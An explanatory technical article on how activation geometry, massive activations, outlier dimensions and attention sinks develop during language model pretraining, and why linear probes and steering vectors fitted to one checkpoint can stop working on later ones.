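# How activation geometry changes during language model pretraining, and why fixed probes and steering strengths stop working

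## Residual streams, checkpoints, linear probes and steering vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers pretrain it by starting from random weights and adjusting them, usually over hundreds of thousands of steps, so that it predicts the next token better across a very large body of text. For each prediction, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Activation geometry describes how far these points lie from the origin, in which directions, and how widely they spread.

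Two common tools depend on that geometry. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects from the activations whether a text has some property, such as containing a harmful request. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to push the model's output towards some behaviour. Researchers mostly fit both to finished models. During pretraining the activations keep changing, so a probe or steering strength fitted partway through can stop working later, even if the model still represents the concept as it did before.

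### The residual stream and its normalisation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of d numbers, the embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, write the rule for layer ℓ as

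h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)),

where F_ℓ covers both blocks. The running vector h is the residual stream. Applying the rule layer by layer gives the definition that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use: the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers.

This additive structure is a large part of why linear tools work. A vector that an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour the same, so no coordinate is special. They set normalisation aside, however, and in trained models a few coordinates grow far larger than the rest.

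Normalisation is the rescaling that keeps the inputs to each block at a standard size. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction and divided by the root mean square alone. Since the root mean square of h equals its length ‖h‖ divided by √d, their RMSNorm comes to

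RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖,

after which the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Before the gain, the output always lies on a sphere of radius √d. In two dimensions, h = (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13); h = (30, 40) becomes exactly the same vector. A block that receives normalised input therefore responds to the direction of h and not to its length. The length still matters when something new joins the sum. Adding (1, 0) turns (3, 4) by about eight degrees and (30, 40) by less than one.

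Architectures differ in where they normalise. The first OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalised the input to each block. For OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, moved normalisation to the output because this made training more stable. After attention, the stream becomes h + RMSNorm(Attention(h)). The blocks of OLMo 2 therefore receive the raw stream, length included, and the vectors they add to it have a standard size, up to the gain. OLMo 2 also normalises the queries and keys, the vectors whose match decides how much one token attends to another, so its attention pattern still does not depend on the length of h. The computation in its MLPs does depend on that length, because their input is not normalised.

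### Checkpoints and the open model suites

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one training step. Researchers can load it, run text through the model as it was at that step, and record the activations. Most developers who publish weights publish only the final ones, so research on pretraining relies on a few fully open projects.

The most controlled of these is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version saw the data in the same order, at 2,097,152 tokens per step for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Differences in geometry between two of these models at the same step therefore cannot come from the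 text they have seen. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained network, one every 1,000 steps, and ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues list a ninth size, with 14 million parameters.

OLMo offers larger and more recent models. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2, along with its data and code. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, more than thirteen times Pythia's total. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of release for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and names Marin and Apertus as comparable open releases. A separate release of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 covers early training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from that release, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step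 36,000.

Step counts are not comparable between these suites, because a step of OLMo 2 7B covers about 4.2 million tokens, twice as many as a step of Pythia. Researchers also rarely measure every checkpoint. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, with all ten early ones but only one in every 10,000 steps after step 3,000, and for OLMo 2 7B it starts at step 1,000. Measuring only some checkpoints misses any change that happens and reverses between them. For the final weights of OLMo 2 7B, Walsh and colleagues finished the training three separate times on different orderings of a smaller, higher-quality data mix and averaged the three results, so a jump in geometry at the final checkpoint may come from the averaging or the new data.

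### The mean and covariance of a cloud of activations

If we run many texts through one checkpoint and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, we get a cloud of points, one per text. For the later arguments, we mostly need two summaries of this cloud, its mean and its covariance. The mean is the average of all the points. The covariance is a d by d matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates and whose other entries show whether two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

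Suppose d is 2 and four texts give the activations (13, 5), (7, −1), (11, 1) and (9, 3). Their mean is (10, 2), and subtracting it leaves the deviations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has a variance of 5, and the average product of the two deviations is 4, so the covariance Σ has 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it. Because the coordinates tend to move together, the cloud of activations is an ellipse stretched along (1, 1). Its variance is 9 in that direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction (1, −1).

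These two directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance, and 9 and 1 are its eigenvalues. A real model has d of each. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes them for the last token's activation in the final layer of OLMo and Pythia checkpoints. The faster the eigenvalues fall off, the fewer directions contain most of the variation. Because the calculation starts by subtracting the mean, a cloud can move far from the origin without changing its covariance. It can also change shape while its centre stays fixed.

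The cloud's centre μ and covariance matrix Σ also determine the mean and variance of a weighted sum of the coordinates. If every point h receives the score w · h + b, the scores have mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. With w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the four points above score 18, 6, 12 and 12, which have mean 12 and variance 18. With w = (1, −1) and the same b, the mean is 8 and the variance is only 2.

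### Linear probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the general method. Researchers take a trained model, leave its weights alone, record its activations on labelled examples, and train a second classifier to predict the label from those activations. In a linear probe the second classifier is the weighted sum just described,

s = w · h + b,

and the probe flags a text when s reaches a threshold T. Here w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the points that score exactly T form a flat boundary at right angles to it.

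There are several ways to choose w. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fit a logistic regression on harmful and benign prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the difference between the two class means, with a threshold halfway between the classes' average scores. To measure accuracy, it multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. The two-dimensional case shows why this correction helps. If two classes share the covariance above and their means differ by (2, 0), the means are 0.89 standard deviations apart along the plain difference. The corrected direction is proportional to (5, −4), which points mostly along the narrow side of the ellipse, and along it the means are 1.49 standard deviations apart. So a well-fitted probe depends on the shape of the whole cloud as well as on the concept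 it detects.

The threshold, T, is a separate choice. Shire and Kim set T to the lowest score that at most 1% of benign calibration prompts reach. With 1,000 prompts, that is near the tenth-highest score. T determines the shares of benign and harmful texts that the probe flags, which are called its operating point. AUROC, a common measure of how well a probe separates the classes, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

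Many probes first standardise the activation by subtracting a stored mean m_i from each coordinate and dividing by a stored standard deviation s_i. The probe is still linear, with weights w_i / s_i and with b lowered by the sum of w_i m_i / s_i. The stored means and standard deviations are therefore part of the probe, like its weights.

### Steering vectors

Where a probe takes a number out of the activations, steering changes them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) applied the now standard method directly to the residual stream, and Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give it in a general form. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and record the activations of both at one layer. The steering vector v is the average difference between the two. During generation they replace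 the stream at that layer with

h + α · v,

where the steering strength α is a single number. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it. Because v spans the whole distance between the two class means, α = 1 carries a point that sits at the negative mean exactly to the positive one. In multiple-choice tests, Hundia and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 at each of 22 layers, 110 steered runs per behaviour, because the best combination differs between behaviours and models.

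Papers define α differently, so the same value may mean a very different push from one paper to another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the steering vector to length one and expresses α as a fraction of the activation's length, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself. Below, α is the plain multiplier in h + α · v unless stated otherwise.

### Reusing a tool on a later checkpoint, and when a concept counts as unchanged

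Reusing a probe on a later checkpoint means applying it to activations from the new weights while keeping w, b, T, the layer and any standardisation statistics fixed. Shire and Kim freeze these quantities and refit nothing. Reusing a steering intervention means keeping v, α and the layer fixed. Only h changes in either formula.

Most work on frozen tools concerns finished models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studies probes that stay in place while developers fine-tune or compress the model, and Shire and Kim study successive public model releases. Extending the same definition to pretraining is reasonable because a later checkpoint has the same width as an earlier one and is trained from its weights, so the old w at least refers to the same coordinates. But the weights may move much further between two pretraining checkpoints than in a light fine-tune,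 so results from one setting may not hold in the other.

When a probe or steering vector fitted on one checkpoint fails on a later one, the concept itself may have changed, or only the activation geometry. To tell these cases apart, a concept counts as unchanged here if a new probe trained on the later checkpoint separates the classes as well as one trained on the earlier checkpoint did, and the concept has the same effect on the model's behaviour as before.

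The first condition requires care early in training. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a lot of information even from networks with random weights, because a classifier can pick up surface features of the input or memorise its training examples. A fresh probe's score therefore means little without a baseline, and a probe trained on Pythia's step 0 checkpoint provides one for each model size.

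The second condition is needed because a probe can detect a property that plays no part in the model's output. The probe may succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, and later layers may never use the property. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied several emotions across checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, added a direction for anger to its activations, and had ChatGPT rate how angry the resulting text was. The direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, and then its effect rose sharply. Yet the model could already write angry text on request at earlier checkpoints.

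This is good evidence that having a concept and responding to its direction are separate things. It is weaker evidence that the concept was linearly readable all along, because the paper's own measure of the anger direction looked like noise before 48% of training. The main experiments also used a single steering strength, 40, throughout, and a push of fixed size may not be the same intervention at every checkpoint. A fair test of whether a new checkpoint responds to the direction has to re-estimate the direction on that checkpoint and search again for the strength.

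## Outlier dimensions and massive activations: what they are and when they appear

In most trained models, a handful of residual stream coordinates take values tens, hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Papers use many names for this, including outlier features, outlier channels, rogue dimensions, residual sinks and massive activations. They often use these names interchangeably, but the names cover two different phenomena. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates on only a few tokens, usually the first token of the text or a punctuation mark. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large on nearly every token.

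A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt will normally miss a massive activation on the first token, but every outlier dimension contributes to its score. Both affect a probe that averages over tokens. If one token in a hundred has a value of 2,000 in some coordinate and the rest have about 0.2, the average for that coordinate is about 20, a hundred times its typical value.

### Extreme values on a few tokens, large coordinates on nearly all

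Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) coined the term "massive activation" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, they found at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 numbers in one layer's output for a short sentence. The largest was 2,622, about 13,000 times the median of 0.2. All four were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after the second layer, stayed almost constant until layer 30 and then faded.

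Massive activations hardly vary with the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the model's four massive activations to zero, it could no longer predict text. When they replaced them with their averages, accuracy on a set of question-answering tests stayed at 69%. Massive activations therefore work as constants that later layers depend on. The tokens that have them also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning.

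Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions are the same as massive activations by applying an existing outlier criterion to the same models. It counts a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA 2 7B had 10 such coordinates and the 13B version had 25. None of them had massive activations.

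The same coordinate can be an outlier dimension and also carry massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, coordinates 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 on the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens. Outlier dimensions can also occur without massive activations. Qwen3-Next has a gate in its attention blocks, and its largest residual value is only 38.5, yet its coordinate 1572 is larger than all others on token after token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a built-in substitute for the attention sink, also has outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

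Papers define outlier dimensions differently and report different counts. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) ranks every absolute value in a layer over 50,000 text fragments and calls a coordinate an outlier if its median value falls in the top 1%. Eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters had between 4 and 38 such coordinates in the last layer, with 36 in Pythia 12B and 24 in OLMo 2 13B. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. In five of the eight models, the last-layer outliers raise the scores of very common words such as "the" in every context, and the other coordinates have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

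### Why the usual test fails for small models

Sun and colleagues also proposed a test for massive activations. A value a in a layer's output h counts as massive if

|a| > 100 and |a| / median(|h|) ≥ 1,000,

with the second threshold meant loosely. This works for models of several billion parameters, but it misses the same pattern in smaller ones. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues give the example of Pythia 14M. In its third layer a few values stand far above all others, as they do in large models, but they stay well below 100, and the largest is only 83 times the median.

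Both halves of the test are also poorly suited to studying training. Massive activations are absent at initialisation and grow gradually, so a threshold would make a continuous rise look like a sudden appearance, at a step that depends on the size of the model. The absolute half is also sensitive to the overall scale of the activations. As explained in the first section, a block with normalised input responds to the direction of the stream and not its length, so a model could in principle halve all its activations with little effect on what its blocks compute. The ratio would stay the same, but a value of 150 would no longer count as massive.

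Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore drop the thresholds and track the ratio of the largest absolute value in a layer's output to the median absolute value. This ratio can be compared across models of all sizes, but it doesn't distinguish massive activations from the largest values in an ordinary distribution.

### The largest-to-median ratio in nine Pythia models

Their study is the most systematic record of how this ratio develops, covering all nine Pythia sizes and at least 37 regularly spaced checkpoints of each. At every checkpoint, they ran the model on 10 random text sequences from the RedPajama dataset and averaged each layer's ratio over them. The ratio depends so little on the text that the standard error of the average was about 2%, even with only 10 sequences.

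By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the 14M model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model. It rises steeply with model size up to 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again beyond 6 billion.

Within a model, how the ratio changes during training depends mainly on layer depth. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, the ratio rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and then falls towards a steady level. In the middle layers, which also have the largest ratios, it rises roughly logarithmically and is still rising when training ends. In Pythia 1B, layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 follow the early-peak pattern and layers 4 to 15 follow the logarithmic one. The difference between the two patterns is clearest in models with 410 million parameters or more.

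A single formula fits both shapes. With t as the training step,

f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀.

The logarithm makes the curve rise, and the exponential factor eventually makes it fall. A sets the height, K is the level at which the curve settles, γ sets how fast the curve rises and falls, t₀ shifts its start, and λ sets how soon the decay outweighs the growth. The curve peaks where λ · x · log(x) = 1, so a smaller λ means a later peak. For example, with γ = 0.001 and t₀ = 1, the peak comes at about step 4,700 if λ = 0.1 and at about step 28,500 if λ = 0.01. If λ = 0.001, the peak would come near step 189,500, after Pythia's training ended, so only the rise would be visible.

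Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each of the 188 layers in the nine models. The mean R², the share of the variation in a series that a fitted curve reproduces, was 0.984. The mean for each model ranged from 0.93 for the smallest to above 0.99 for the 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B sizes.

This formula describes the data well, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about why massive activations grow or how they will change with further training. Each layer has its own five parameters, fitted to as few as 27 points on a smooth curve, and the authors picked the formula after trying several others. They do not explain why it should have this form. They also kept λ above zero in every fit, so every fitted curve peaks and then declines, even if the data do not. The prediction that the middle layers would peak and then decline with longer training therefore comes from the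 formula and has not been observed.

The study also tested whether architecture alone predicts the five parameters. The authors trained standard machine-learning models on features such as a layer's relative depth and the number of attention heads per coordinate, then tested them on held-out layers. The models predicted the steady level K fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, and λ less well, at 0.66. For γ, which strongly affects when the peak arrives, the best R² was 0.06, little better than guessing the average. Someone planning a training run could therefore estimate roughly how large the ratio will end up, but not when it will peak. Even the size estimate comes from a single family of similar architectures.

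### A rising ratio can hide a falling maximum

An earlier study of the same suite seems to contradict the steady climb in the middle layers. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked the largest absolute value in the residual stream, without dividing by a median, in small Pythia models (19M to 1.3B under the suite's older names). At every size, the maximum rose quickly at the start of training, peaked and then slowly declined. In the 125M model, the peak came later and the decline was gentler than in smaller models.

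The first two blocks had hardly any outliers. The maximum reached full size by the second or third block, then fell almost to the level of the rest of the stream in the last few blocks. This matches the pattern Sun and colleagues found for massive activations in fully trained models. But Conjecture took the maximum over all tokens and coordinates, so its measurement cannot distinguish a spike on one token from a coordinate that is large on every token.

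The ratio of the largest value in a layer to the median can rise while the largest value falls, if the median falls proportionally more. Suppose the largest value drops from 1,000 to 800 and the median drops from 1 to 0.5. The ratio then rises from 1,000 to 1,600.

In a follow-up to the Pythia study, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) observed this. They trained a model with 51 million parameters for 40,000 steps and recorded its activations every 50 steps. At the attention sink, they divided the largest coordinate of the token's vector by the vector's median. In the fifth of eight layers, this ratio kept rising throughout training and reached about 400. The largest value peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the median fell faster. The five-parameter formula fitted the ratio with an R² of 0.999, but the fit does not reveal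 that the massive activation shrank during the second half of the run.

Of the 398 sizeable coordinates that McClendon and colleagues followed in that layer, 382 rose and then fell, as the largest one did, and larger ones tended to peak later. Probes and steering vectors act on the raw stream, so they depend on the absolute values, and the ratio alone can't show whether those values are rising or falling.

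Not every model has such a peak. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) examined the version of OLMo 7B released in April 2024, with a checkpoint every 500 steps up to step 10,000 and sparser ones up to step 449,000. In layer 24, the length of the first token's vector grew linearly throughout pretraining, while the lengths of the other tokens' vectors settled at small values. The paper used a single two-sentence prompt and one layer, so the linear growth may not hold across the model. Still, this growth is the opposite of the decline in small Pythia models, so one model family's curve may not apply to another.

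### When massive activations appear and which coordinates they occupy

In Pythia, massive activations appear very early in training. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length of the first token's vector in the 410M and 6.9B models from step 1 to the end of training. The length spiked at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Most attention heads began to concentrate on the first token at the same time, and both changes persisted. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues could not have pinpointed this change because their 37 evenly spaced checkpoints are almost 4,000 steps apart.

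In the finished 410M model, the spike always formed at layer 5, whatever the input. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) retrained a model of the same architecture and again found that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. A version with a learned gate on the attention output had much lower attention to the first token throughout training and much weaker spikes at the end.

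Which coordinates spike varies with the random seed. EleutherAI trained Pythia 410M several times with different seeds, and McClendon and colleagues compared three of the runs. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third, with no overlap. Within a run, the largest coordinates settle early. In the default run, the three that were largest at step 143,000 had been the top three since about step 4,000. In the 51M model, the largest coordinate changed from 221 to 308 to 207 before settling near step 5,000.

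So if a probe is fitted at step 2,000, the extreme coordinates may be different by step 10,000, but if it is fitted at step 10,000, they will probably be the same at the end of training. Their relative size keeps changing, however. At first, no gap in size separates the largest coordinates at the sink token, which is the first token, from the others. McClendon and colleagues sorted the coordinates by size and measured the largest ratio between neighbours. In Pythia 410M, this ratio rose from near 1, meaning no gap, at the start of training to about 17 by the end. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the share of the sink token's squared length in the top three of its 1,024 coordinates grew from 55% to 99%. The ratio of the largest coordinate to the median had mostly settled by step 10,000 and showed little of this change.

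### Outlier dimensions during training

Outlier dimensions are coordinates that are large on nearly all tokens. Research on how they develop during training began with BERT, an encoder model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that the published BERT models depend heavily on two or three output coordinates, which were abnormally large on up to 95% of tokens in a brief check. No public pretraining checkpoints existed at the time, so they trained their own BERT-medium model, with 8 layers and 512 coordinates, on a collection of books and saved it every 2,000 steps.

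Kovaleva and colleagues tracked BERT's LayerNorm gains and biases, the learned numbers that scale and shift each coordinate after normalisation. BERT normalises the output of every layer, so a large gain or bias directly produces a large coordinate. The gains and biases began to diverge from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the training loss started to fall. By the end of training, coordinate 417 was more than three standard deviations from the average in both gain and bias. The published BERT-medium has two such coordinates. The study didn't establish whether the divergence helped the loss to fall or only accompanied it. Because it tracked weights in an encoder with its own batch size and data, the 50,000-step figure does not carry over to Pythia or OLMo.

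In decoder models, which predict the next token, outlier dimensions emerge much sooner. Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and averaged each coordinate's absolute value over 500,000 tokens. They called a coordinate an outlier if this average was more than six times the average over all coordinates. Outliers soon became numerous, then their share gradually fell and levelled off. They formed mainly where a block reads from the residual stream. Outliers also emerged early in Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, though they took longer to emerge in OLMo.

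Nrusimha and colleagues found that the values of an ordinary coordinate followed a bell curve around zero, while outlier coordinates had averages well away from zero. They conclude that outliers differ from other coordinates more by a shift than by a wider scale. An outlier dimension of this kind moves the mean of the activations without necessarily stretching their distribution, and it adds a nearly fixed amount to the score of any probe that gives that dimension weight.

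Macocco and colleagues counted outlier dimensions in the last layer at successive checkpoints of Pythia 12B. They also set those dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's next-word accuracy fell.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy lost by zeroing them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 0.2 |
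| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 5.4 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 8.7 |

The model has 38 outlier dimensions at step 4,000, about as many as at the end of training, but only 11 of them are still outliers by then. Of the 21 at step 64,000, 18 remain outliers to the end, and another 18 appear later. Massive activations in Pythia 410M settled into fixed coordinates much earlier, although the two studies differ in model size, layer and token position. The model also comes to rely on outlier dimensions only after they appear. Removing them at step 4,000 barely reduces its accuracy, but removing them at the end of training reduces it by a fifth.

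A third record comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, ran 500 documents through checkpoints of the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B and computed two measures of how far a few values stand out. For a vector x with n entries, they are

max-sparsity = max|x| / median|x|

norm-sparsity = √n · ‖x‖₂ / ‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length and ‖x‖₁ the sum of absolute values. Max-sparsity has the same form as the Pythia ratio and reacts to a single extreme entry. Norm-sparsity uses every entry, and equals 1 when all have the same size. For (1, 1, 1, 9), max-sparsity is 9 and norm-sparsity about 1.5.

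The two measures gave very similar curves. Both rose early in training, most strongly in the early layers and above all in the embedding, before the first block. In the embedding, 10 values ended up outside the full range of values at initialisation. Past layer 12, Merrill found at most one such value per layer and usually none. Typical activations shrank over training while these few grew, and both changes raised the ratio.

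That depth profile differs from the one in Pythia, where the first few layers have much smaller extremes than the middle ones. It also seems to conflict with the huge first-token vectors in layer 24 of the April version of OLMo. The most likely explanation is that Merrill measured mostly outlier dimensions. An OLMo embedding depends on the token, not its position, so being first in a text can't cause a spike in the embedding. If the histograms average over tokens, they would also reduce a spike on one token of a 2,048-token document by a factor of about 2,000. However, the two versions of OLMo 7B are separate training runs, and no one seems to have applied both kinds of measurement to the same run.

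### Models from 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence for newer models. Measurements over training appear to come almost entirely from Pythia, the 2024 OLMo models and models that researchers trained for the purpose. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports on a more recent run that used NVFP4, a four-bit number format that makes training cheaper. The largest coordinate fluctuated strongly early in training and settled after about 10,000 steps, and the outliers gathered in the last few layers. In Pythia, massive activations are smaller in the first and last few layers than in the middle ones, so where the extreme values appear may depend on the architecture and number format as well as on training time.

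The public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B could fill part of the gap. The earliest ones used in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) are from 4.2 billion tokens into training for Olmo 3 and 210 billion for Apertus. Pythia already had the first-token spike at about 2 billion tokens, and 210 billion tokens is about 70% of its full training run. If the newer models develop on a similar schedule, these checkpoints would show how massive activations grow and decline but not how they begin.

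## Why training produces outliers

Researchers can explain massive activations more fully than outlier dimensions, because a massive activation starts in one identifiable block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed them block by block through open models of the Llama and Qwen families. (The lead author, Shangwen Sun, is not the Mingjie Sun who led the 2024 study that coined the term.)

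### How one early block creates a massive activation

Sun and colleagues count attention and MLP blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks. In each model, one or two early "step-up" blocks add extreme values to a few coordinates of a few tokens. These values persist because the residual stream is a sum and the middle blocks change the same coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the output, "step-down" blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which brings the coordinates back to their normal range.

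| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The step-up entry for Llama 3 8B comes from *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), which locates the source in the second layer's MLP, block 4. Every step-up block in the table is an MLP, but attention blocks do some of the cancelling.

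The MLPs in these models compute

F(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

Here x is the normalised input, the three W's are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. On tokens that spike, it changes almost nothing, so each output coordinate k is roughly a sum of products of two linear functions of x. That makes it a quadratic form:

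F(x)_k ≈ xᵀ U_k x, where U_k = Σ_i W_down[k, i] · g_i u_iᵀ,

and g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up. U_k is far larger for the coordinates that spike than for the rest. For those coordinates, W_down has a few unusually large entries, and the matching g_i and u_i point in nearly the same direction, so their product is close to a square. A single eigenvalue λ, with a unit eigenvector s, then dominates the symmetric part of U_k, and

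F(x)_k ≈ λ (s · x)² = λ · d · cos²(s, x).

The last step relies on the length of a normalised vector, which is √d before the learned gain, or 64 in Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096. An input in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, so the output is about λ. An input at 60 degrees to s gives 1,024 λ. The spiking coordinates share almost the same s and differ in λ, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

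Almost any token will spike if it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item in that position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them spiked, depending on the model. The same items rarely spiked later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies a fixed linear map to it, and these maps turn it towards s. Full stops and line breaks also attend mostly to themselves in early layers, because their embeddings line up with the RMSNorm gain, which makes them unusually large after normalisation. The few items that did not spike when placed first were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

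Very few weights produce massive activations. Oh and colleagues set to zero the five rows of W_gate and the five of W_up that produce the largest values in Llama 3 8B, which together make up 0.0005% of its weights. Average perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 8.2 to 122.7 on three text collections. When they instead kept those rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices, it rose to 21.0. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also traces massive activations to a single layer, where the RMSNorm parameters and the MLP weights produce them jointly.

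These findings describe finished models and don't explain why training builds such a block. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model, 688 when a single linear layer replaced each MLP, and 637 when the model had only attention blocks. Spikes still appeared in both variants, but they were smaller and built up over several layers. The quadratic amplifier therefore makes massive activations larger and more abrupt, but they can form without it.

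### How normalisation turns a spike into an attention sink

Suppose a token's residual stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, with 2,600 in one, 1,200 in another and about 0.2 in each of the rest. The vector's length is about 2,864, so RMSNorm multiplies it by 64/2,864. The two spikes become 58 and 27, and the other values shrink to about 0.004. Without the spikes, those other values would be about 1.

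After normalisation, two tokens with the same spikes would have almost the same vector, even if their other values were quite different. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between spiking tokens varies before the step-up block and is close to 1 after it. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same input for every spiking token, although the raw stream still contains each token's own values.

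An attention head computes a key from this input. Because only two or three coordinates of the input matter, the keys of spiking tokens lie in one or two dimensions of a 128-dimensional space and hardly change from text to text. Training can align the queries of other tokens with this nearly constant key, so that the spiking token always gets a high attention score and becomes an attention sink.

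The sink is useful because softmax, which turns a head's scores into attention weights, makes those weights add up to 1. A head therefore can't attend to nothing, but it can add little to the stream by putting most of its weight on a sink that passes on a small vector. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models must form sinks on some tasks where the right output depends on whether a trigger appears.

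The retrained models show that sinks and spikes can occur separately. Sun and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if, on average, it gave more than 30% of its attention to one position in the first half of a 64-token text.

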